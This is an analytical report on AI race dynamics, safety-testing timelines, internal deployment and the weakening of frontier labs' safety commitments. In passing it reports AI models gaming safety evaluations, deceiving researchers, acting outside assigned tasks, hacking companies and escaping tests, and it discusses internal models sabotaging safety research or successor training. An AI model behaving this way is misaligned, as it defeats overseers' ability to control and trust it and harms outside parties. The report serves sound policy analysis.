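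The 7.5% is a remainder, not a direct measurement of greed or ambition. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then makes the contest just strong enough for them to choose that share. He shows that discounting and shared hazard are too weak to explain such a fast race. His estimate of how much the contest matters also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule. If he removes the shared-hazard problem first, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The two motives multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, these shares fall to 69% and 20%.

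Gan's results on restraint by a single lab are more useful. If one lab adopts the slow pace, its two rivals cut the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a firm that credibly commits to caution can slow its rivals, but Gan's results suggest that one cautious company would not be nearly enough.

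Requiring more safety work has a similar weakness. If all three labs raise the share of compute they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing faster with the other 75%, which goes to capability research. Gan also finds that more labs make the race more dangerous, with a 53% chance of catastrophe for two labs and 81% for four. In his model each new lab brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total, so the link between more competitors and more danger appears under both assumptions.

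All these numbers come from a scenario, and the 75% is a judgement that many AI researchers would consider far too high. Gan cites surveys in which their median estimates of the danger were between 5 and 10%. With an estimate below about 12%, his model can't reproduce the assumed race.

### What people did in a simulated race

In these models, firms calculate their best move perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests how people actually behave. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Their average age was about 28, and 44% came from South Africa.

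Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other person. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The players also earned points in each round.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 points | 2 points |

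The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Winners, but not losers, also risked a "setback" that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum chance of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that chance.

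Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and about 7 at 90%. From the second round on, participants still chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also expected participants' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how participants played, but it did not.

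They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. If a player who has just chosen Safe would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next, the main analysis finds that this chance rises to about 65% when the rival has just chosen Unsafe. In a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, it rises only to 57%, and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. People who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

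The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, a player who would choose Unsafe 50% of the time when level would choose it about 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead. This result is only just statistically significant, and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out players' first moves. After a player has chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappears or reverses slightly, with players who are ahead choosing Unsafe more often. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

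To explain the results, they simulated a population of players who tend to copy whatever strategy earns the most. They included four strategies:

- always Safe;
- always Unsafe;
- start with Safe, then copy the rival's last move;
- start with Unsafe, then copy the rival's last move.

When players in the simulation strongly favour successful strategies, constant Unsafe play dominates at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the most common strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival; at 90%, it is to start with Safe and then copy. Constant Safe play never lasts, because a rival can choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on, and win every race by half a step at very little risk. The same undercutting forces the leader to give up safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. But people's choices in the experiment were much less orderly, and the simulation matched them best when its players favoured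 successful strategies only weakly and often switched strategies at random.

The experiment supports Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that competitors respond to each other, though it shows more clearly that recklessness spreads than that threats keep people careful. Its results are harder to apply to companies because participants had only a few minutes and a few pounds at stake. A setback also hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas a disaster caused by one AI developer could also hurt its rivals and the public.

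### What an accident costs a developer

Taken literally, the formula s = Δ/e predicts that developers who are almost level will take hardly any precautions. The leading developers are close together, yet they take precautions. OpenAI, for example, paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. Part of the reason may be that even accidents much smaller than the disasters in the models cost companies money.

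Customers avoid products that leak their data or delete their files, and courts can make companies pay for the damage. Some safety work also makes a product better, since an AI model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell. The trade-off between speed and safety that every race model assumes is much weaker or absent for such work.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains why these incentives don't extend to the largest risks. When a product harms its buyers, lost sales and legal liability both push the company to be careful. The market does much less to prevent catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers. Liability also weakens once the damage is larger than the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it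 is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. It would save money by rejecting a $10 billion safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $100 billion in expected damage.

Reputation gives companies a similarly limited incentive to be safe. In Trout's example, an AI accident like the 1979 one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each company would bear only part of that loss, but it pays the full cost of its own precautions. Safety research also benefits competitors who did not pay for it. Both problems resemble the shared hazard in Gan's model, where a lab takes into account only a third of the danger it creates.

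Insurers could fill part of the gap, because a company that has to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to inspect the developers it covers and charge the careless ones more. Insurance can also make a developer less careful, since someone else pays for the damage. Trout expects the benefits to outweigh this problem only if governments step in, for example by requiring cover for catastrophic risks from a specialised insurer, ideally one that the insured developers own together. (He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the idea.)

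Ordinary commercial pressure therefore favours precautions against frequent, visible failures. A developer in a close race has more reason to cut work to prevent rare disasters, such as looking for signs that an AI model is hiding its goals, because customers would not notice the cut. The race models apply best to this kind of safety work.

### Whether faster progress would make the leader safer

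An intelligence explosion would multiply leads, and a larger lead makes the leader safer in *Racing to the Precipice*. Suppose a follower could gain 20 months of ordinary progress by dropping every precaution. A six-month lead is then a Δ of 0.3. Once the leader's research runs ten times faster, that lead equals five years of ordinary progress, and Δ rises to 3. The follower could no longer catch up by dropping precautions, so the leader could maintain full safety at any level of enmity in the model. This is an inference from the formula that Armstrong and colleagues do not draw.

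The advantage may not last, because it depends on the follower working at the old speed. Once the follower also automates its research, skipping 20 months of precautions gains it 200 months of ordinary progress. The leader is still only 60 months ahead, so Δ is back at 0.3. The leader stays safe for longer only if AI also speeds up safety work, so that precautions take less time.

The race could also become more dangerous just before the explosion. If the first developer to automate its research will pull far ahead, arriving a few weeks earlier becomes much more valuable, and developers who are still level with each other have the strongest reason to cut safety. Gan's model gives this worry some support. When he shortens the period he studies to less than about 13 months without changing the strength of the contest, the labs race even faster.

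## How much time developers give to safety testing before a release

Race models treat safety as a single number that a developer can raise or lower. At a real company, the closest thing outsiders can observe is how long it tests a new model before releasing it. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months, while people who tested some of its later models said they had only days. No consistent series of testing times exists for any one company or for the industry, and the public figures measure different things. The nearest substitute is miclchen's compilation, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

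| Model and release | Documented time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | Use inside OpenAI, including safety testing |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Unknown | Google's first safety document came about three weeks after release |
| OpenAI models, spring 2025 | Days | Time that staff and outside testers had |
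| GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks | METR's access before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Six weeks | Use inside Anthropic before the announcement |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 13 days | Gap between US government clearance and release |

Individual cases are more informative than any trend in testing time, because the apparent trend depends on which models are compared. Testing time appears to have fallen sharply between GPT-4 and the OpenAI models of spring 2025, but to have quadrupled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and neither comparison is sound.

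### A week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the framework's tests into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described these events anonymously.

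OpenAI did not dispute that the team had a week for the tests, but a member of the preparedness team told the Post that this was enough to complete them. The team had done dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team member admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

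Other testing took much longer. More than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, tested successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. They started about two months before the launch and continued for more than a month after it. OpenAI published the system card, its report on the model's safety, on August 8, almost three months after the launch.

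OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Post's article doesn't connect the two events, so the article is good evidence of pressure to meet a deadline but not of a race with Google in particular.

### Days for testers, and a late report from Google

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, as *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) notes. One current tester called the practice "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* names Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of.

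OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency claim is plausible for tests that a computer can grade, since a company can run thousands of coding problems overnight and would gain nothing by spreading them over several weeks. But City AM reports that some researchers inside the company thought it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. If they were right, OpenAI had cut some of the testing as well as speeding it up. Although the testers were anonymous, and testers may always want more time, the complaint came from both inside and outside the company.

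Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet, but without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and safety tests. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, the day OpenAI released its competing o3 model. In it, Google postponed the detailed technical report until the 2.5 models became generally available, although people were already using the preview.

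Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the six-page card "meager", while Google told Fortune that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate". A longer report appeared in late June. Fortune reported that when 60 British lawmakers complained in August, Google replied that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had checked the model. The delay stopped outsiders from judging the tests while the model was new, though Google's reply may well be true and a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. Google has since been more punctual. The Gemini 3 Pro card on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page is dated November 18, 2025, the day Google released the model.

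GPT-5 is the best-documented case from 2025. METR received access on July 10, four weeks before the August 7 release, and actively evaluated the model for three of those weeks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and METR had access for exactly 20. According to miclchen, this was apparently the longest documented window among recent models.

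### Releases weeks apart in 2026

In a July 2026 memo that WIRED obtained, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that "release cycles have come down greatly" because the company was training models much faster. He added that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. The memo accompanied a reorganisation that put the safety teams under the head of alignment, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving.

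The US government cleared GPT-5.6 on June 26 under a voluntary scheme, and OpenAI released it on July 9, according to Callahan in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*. Its main competitor was Anthropic's Fable. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, thought the two were far ahead of every other model. Neither company could therefore assume that customers would wait if it delayed a release.

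The best evidence that companies do stop for safety reasons also came from the following months. In August, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It released the model in September and two smaller GPT-6 models later that month. It then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and done things outside its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards.

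This cancellation is hard to reconcile with the idea that testing had become a formality. It also weakens the argument that a company with frequent releases can keep tests short because each model changes little and earlier results still apply. The name GPT-6.1 suggests a small update, yet its behaviour was bad enough to stop the launch. However, cancelling a model is easier for a company that releases one every few weeks than it would be if the next were a year away, because the company loses less when it can soon offer another.

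A few days later, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's problem was its culture rather than a missing rule. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", but that the consequences of its errors were growing as its models became more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI fails to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing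 a disaster.

OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address some of the failures Robinson cited, such as agents escaping from tests, but not his complaint about the pace of launches. His job gave him a close view of how OpenAI prepared its releases, but his essay is one insider's judgement about culture and can't show how many days of testing any model lost.

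### What more time would allow

Some dangers take a long time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A tester with one week could have found them only by luck or by already knowing where to look. Automated tests are least helpful for finding such dangers, because someone has to think of a danger before writing a test for it.

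Trials with human participants are also slow. To learn whether a model would help someone with dangerous biology, a company can compare the work of people who have the model with the work of people who don't. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview with a virology task, and also compared it with an older model. Organisers have to find suitable participants, give them time to work and get experts to grade the results. The human evaluations for GPT-4o fitted into a week, but they took weeks to prepare and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

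Developers continue training a model and adjusting its safeguards until shortly before release, so testers who start early may examine a different version from the one the public gets. Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models. The company replied that these were basically identical to the ones it released.

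Even a small difference can matter if it affects the safeguards. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration of the safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. A company could solve this by freezing the model and then allowing several weeks for tests, but it has the most to lose from that delay when the race is close.

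Developers also need time to act on what testers find. METR shared its preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, six days before the release. That is enough time to cancel a launch or restrict a feature, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o was a sensible answer to this problem, because a team with a safe alternative ready can act on bad test results without missing the launch date.

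More time would not fix every problem with safety testing. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 and its unedited chain of thought, but METR's measurement of how long a task the model could handle still depended heavily on how METR chose to score the runs. METR (2026) also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published.

An intelligence explosion would make the conflict between testing and speed much worse. At today's pace, a developer loses about a month of progress to the 20 business days of testing in the European code. If research ran ten times faster, the same test would lose it as much progress as it now makes in nine months. Automated tests could speed up along with the research, but trials with human participants could not, so companies would have the strongest reason to drop those trials.

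### Models in use before their release

Testing before a release protects the public, but a company's own staff start using a model earlier. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Testing that ends on launch day comes too late to prevent any harm the model does inside the company in those weeks. The six months before GPT-4's release are also less reassuring, since a long wait can mean long internal use of a model that nobody has finished testing.

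Internal models can in some ways do more damage than public ones. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models often have access to training systems, security controls and the weights of other models. A model with that access could sabotage safety research or tamper with the training of its successor. Companies also remove safeguards from some internal models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the "helpful-only" models that developers use for research, which comply with any request.

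Developers have good reasons to test versions of a model with fewer safeguards, since testers who want to know whether a model can break into a network learn little if it refuses to try. But the isolation around the model then has to work, and in the summer of 2026 it failed at two companies. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies in tests that ran without the monitoring Anthropic uses for public versions. Anthropic then stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, which removed one source of danger but also meant it learned less about what the models could do.

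Alan Chan, lead author of the September paper on intelligence explosions, discussed these incidents with reporters at a briefing in Washington on September 29. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports his warning that internal models often have not gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He also thought that the tests companies publish may not represent how they use their models. Chan suggested that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents, but did not say which. The companies' own accounts support his claim about missing safeguards, but they cover only a few tests and can't show how often safeguards are missing.

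The gap between internal and public models may widen as AI becomes more useful for research. Field and colleagues heard in 12 of their 25 interviews that companies would hold back their best research models to avoid helping competitors, and in ten that companies would rather spend scarce computing power on their own work than on customers. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. A company that reasons this way might never release its most capable model, and then no launch date would prompt anyone to test it.

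Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable model internally, and to argue there that this use is safe. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes more specific questions, such as what share of changes to a company's training systems a human expert reviews, and how the company has stress-tested its safeguards. Outsiders would learn more about safety during automated research from the answers than from the length of a pre-release test, but they would still need a way to check the answers.

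## How safety commitments were rewritten as competition grew

In September 2023, Anthropic said in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would stop if its safety work fell behind its research. It dropped this rule in February 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added wording to their safety frameworks that lets them take fewer precautions if a competitor is careless. All three companies cited the behaviour of other developers as a reason for the changes. Their documents are therefore unusually direct evidence of how rivalry affects safety commitments, though a weaker commitment does not always mean weaker practice.

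### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) modelled its policy loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards a model with those abilities would need. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself.

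Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases if its models advanced faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. It planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to have the tests trigger early, when a model would still need about six times more effective compute to become truly dangerous. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold growth allowed between tests, a model that passed one test should not become dangerous before the next. If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

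In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. It described the policy as something it was "unilaterally adopting".

The first version left little room for arguments about competitors. Anthropic would judge its models against a world without other advanced AI systems. It explained in a footnote that this was to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic would loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then only in consultation with governments.

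That exception soon grew. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in London. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many people kept thinking the promise to pause was binding. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

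Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But this version took effect on May 14, 2025 with a narrower ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company activated ASL-3 for the first time. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that a few insiders made little difference. That argument is plausible, but Anthropic still relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

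### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic (2026) attributed the February rewrite partly to tests being less conclusive than it had expected. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. More powerful models are available by the time such a study ends, and faster AI progress would make this problem worse.

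Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models reached dangerous thresholds, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. The company also doubted that it could meet its higher standards alone. RAND considers its SL5 security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher standards to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

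Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old rule discouraged honesty. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold triggers huge costs or a pause, a company has a reason not to admit it.

The rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, the company attributes this change to "a collective action problem". The main differences from the first version are these:

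| | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause, but commits to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Competitors' models | Excluded from the baseline | Can help to justify going ahead, with extra approval |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Required, with details to follow | Recommended for the whole industry, with no promise to follow them alone |
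| Future safety work | Plans and finances that allow for a pause | A public roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Public reporting | Test results where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Some commitments in the new policy are firm. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, or better ones, whatever its competitors do. Its Risk Reports must cover every public model and any internal model that poses much greater risks than earlier ones, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also acknowledge in these reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Covering internal models partly addresses the problem that outsiders never hear about some of them, although six months between reports is a long gap at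 the doubled pace METR estimated.

If competitors' models play a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees the company, must both approve. Outside experts must review a report only if it is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review.

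Anthropic would have to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it must match their precautions before going ahead.

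The first rule lets safety work take as long as the lead lasts, much as in *Racing to the Precipice*. The second resembles the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, where each firm holds back while the others do. Neither rule applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a developer has the strongest reason to cut corners. A single careless company cancels the second rule, and even with careful competitors, Anthropic would need strong evidence about work that those competitors may keep secret.

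Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards it could relax if other developers were careless, but now begins with weaker ones and promises stricter ones only if others adopt them or it has a clear lead. They add that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections but gave up commitments to future ones, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models, which is now only a recommendation.

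The policy remains voluntary. Anthropic can change it with its board's approval, after consulting the trust, and can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions, five of them that year.

### What other companies wrote about careless rivals

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no clause about competitors. The company added one in April 2025, the month in which the Financial Times reported that it had cut testing from months to days. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it attached three more conditions:

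- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change;
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The last condition prevents the worst kind of spiral, because two companies that each promise to stay safer than the other can't take turns lowering their safety standards. But a third company without such a promise can still lead both to lower theirs almost to its level.

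OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but can't block a release by withholding one, though the board can reverse the decision. Competitors can also affect safety decisions under the framework in a less conspicuous way. When the advisory group judges whether a model's ordinary safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to that judgement.

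Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, compared the frameworks of 13 organisations for GovAI and found that at least six allowed for comparisons with competitors' models. The other four used these wordings as of October 2025:

| Company | Comparison | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | It may adjust its recommended security levels |
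| Meta | What would happen without "this particular model" | A model is "critical" only if the catastrophe would not occur without it |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including models with downloadable weights | It considers how much capability the new model adds |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | A model must provide "material" help beyond these |

Meta's wording has an odd result if read strictly. If two models could each help someone carry out the same attack, neither would count as critical, because the attacker could use the other model instead.

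Google DeepMind's revisions show that frameworks can also get stronger. In February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September it removed that line but kept the argument that some precautions do little for society unless the whole field takes them.

Vague wording can have the same effect as an explicit exception, because it lets a company continue development without revising its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say.

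### How small additions become a large risk

All these clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The concept is useful because stopping a chatbot from explaining something protects nobody if any library book explains it equally well. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accordingly recommends safety frameworks for models that are more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools". The concept becomes a problem when the existing tools include a competitor's dangerous model.

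Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1%, and three developers each consider another half a percentage point acceptable. They release models one after another, and each developer compares its model with the world at the time of its own release.

| Release | Risk before | Added risk | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1.0% | 0.5 points | 1.5% |
| Developer B | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 2.0% |
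| Developer C | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 2.5% |

Every developer has kept to its limit, but the risk is two and a half times what it was. The later additions look smaller in relative terms, because A raised the existing risk by half and C by only a quarter. If all three then replace their models under the same rule, each adds another half a percentage point and the total reaches 4%.

A fixed baseline would have stopped the second increase. If each developer had to compare its models with a world without advanced AI, as Anthropic promised in 2023, its models together could never add more than half a percentage point, however many it released. The total would stay at 2.5%, which is still an increase, so a fixed baseline only limits the problem.

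Companies still use fixed baselines for some purposes. OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous in biology by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023. Companies use the moving baseline later, when they decide how much protection a dangerous model needs.

Whether risks add up like this depends on the danger. A terrorist who already has access to an unprotected model may gain nothing from a second one. Williams and colleagues explain that this is true only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and would not find the two models more useful together than separately. They consider the last condition unlikely, because models have different strengths. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of people who use a carelessly made product. The risks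 of AI systems escaping human control come close to adding up in full. If three models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 2.97%.

A company also needs to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its own Claude Opus 4, it could not tell for certain whether the model had crossed the threshold. It would know much less about a rival's model. A company under pressure also has an incentive to believe that its competitors are careless.

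### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world more dangerous. It says that if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

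There is some evidence that a leading company can influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Anthropic notes that California and New York now require large developers to publish such frameworks. A company with no competitive models might have had fewer imitators. But Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding anything like its Risk Reports.

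The argument depends on how much a careful company's presence speeds up everyone else. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads and 20% if a careless one does. If both race and are equally likely to lead, the average is 15%. If the careful company stops, the careless one will lead, and the risk will be 20% if it keeps the same pace. But with no rival close behind, it has less reason to hurry. If slowing down lowers its risk to 12%, the careful company has made the world safer by stopping.

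Nobody has measured these numbers. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint slows its rivals and lowers the danger. But Gan treats the three labs alike, so the result doesn't show what happens when the most careful lab falls behind.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and then used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and explained why. They prefer the last option because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Their defence of candour is sensible, but it also implies that the industry's best-known safety promise was probably never going to stop development.

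They also say that a pause by a leading company would have been a costly and therefore believable signal that it considered the danger real, and might have pushed governments to act. If a company calls the risk unacceptable in a report but releases the model anyway, the report is unlikely to have the same effect. They argue that if the problem is collective, then by Anthropic's own reasoning it should campaign harder for regulation.

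The weakness of the frontier argument is that every developer can use it. Pachocki uses a version of it when he argues for building well-behaved AI as a defence against badly behaved AI. Each company can sincerely believe that it is the careful one, and each knows less about its rivals than about itself. The argument also gets stronger as competitors become more reckless, so it gives a company the most reason to continue when the race is most dangerous.

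Williams and colleagues offer a comparison from liability law. A person works in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully claim that the worker would have become ill even without that owner's mine. Some courts hold every owner liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm that all of them helped cause.

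### "Not a safe AI company"

Critics made a similar objection on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, they wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused Anthropic of using its safety image to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

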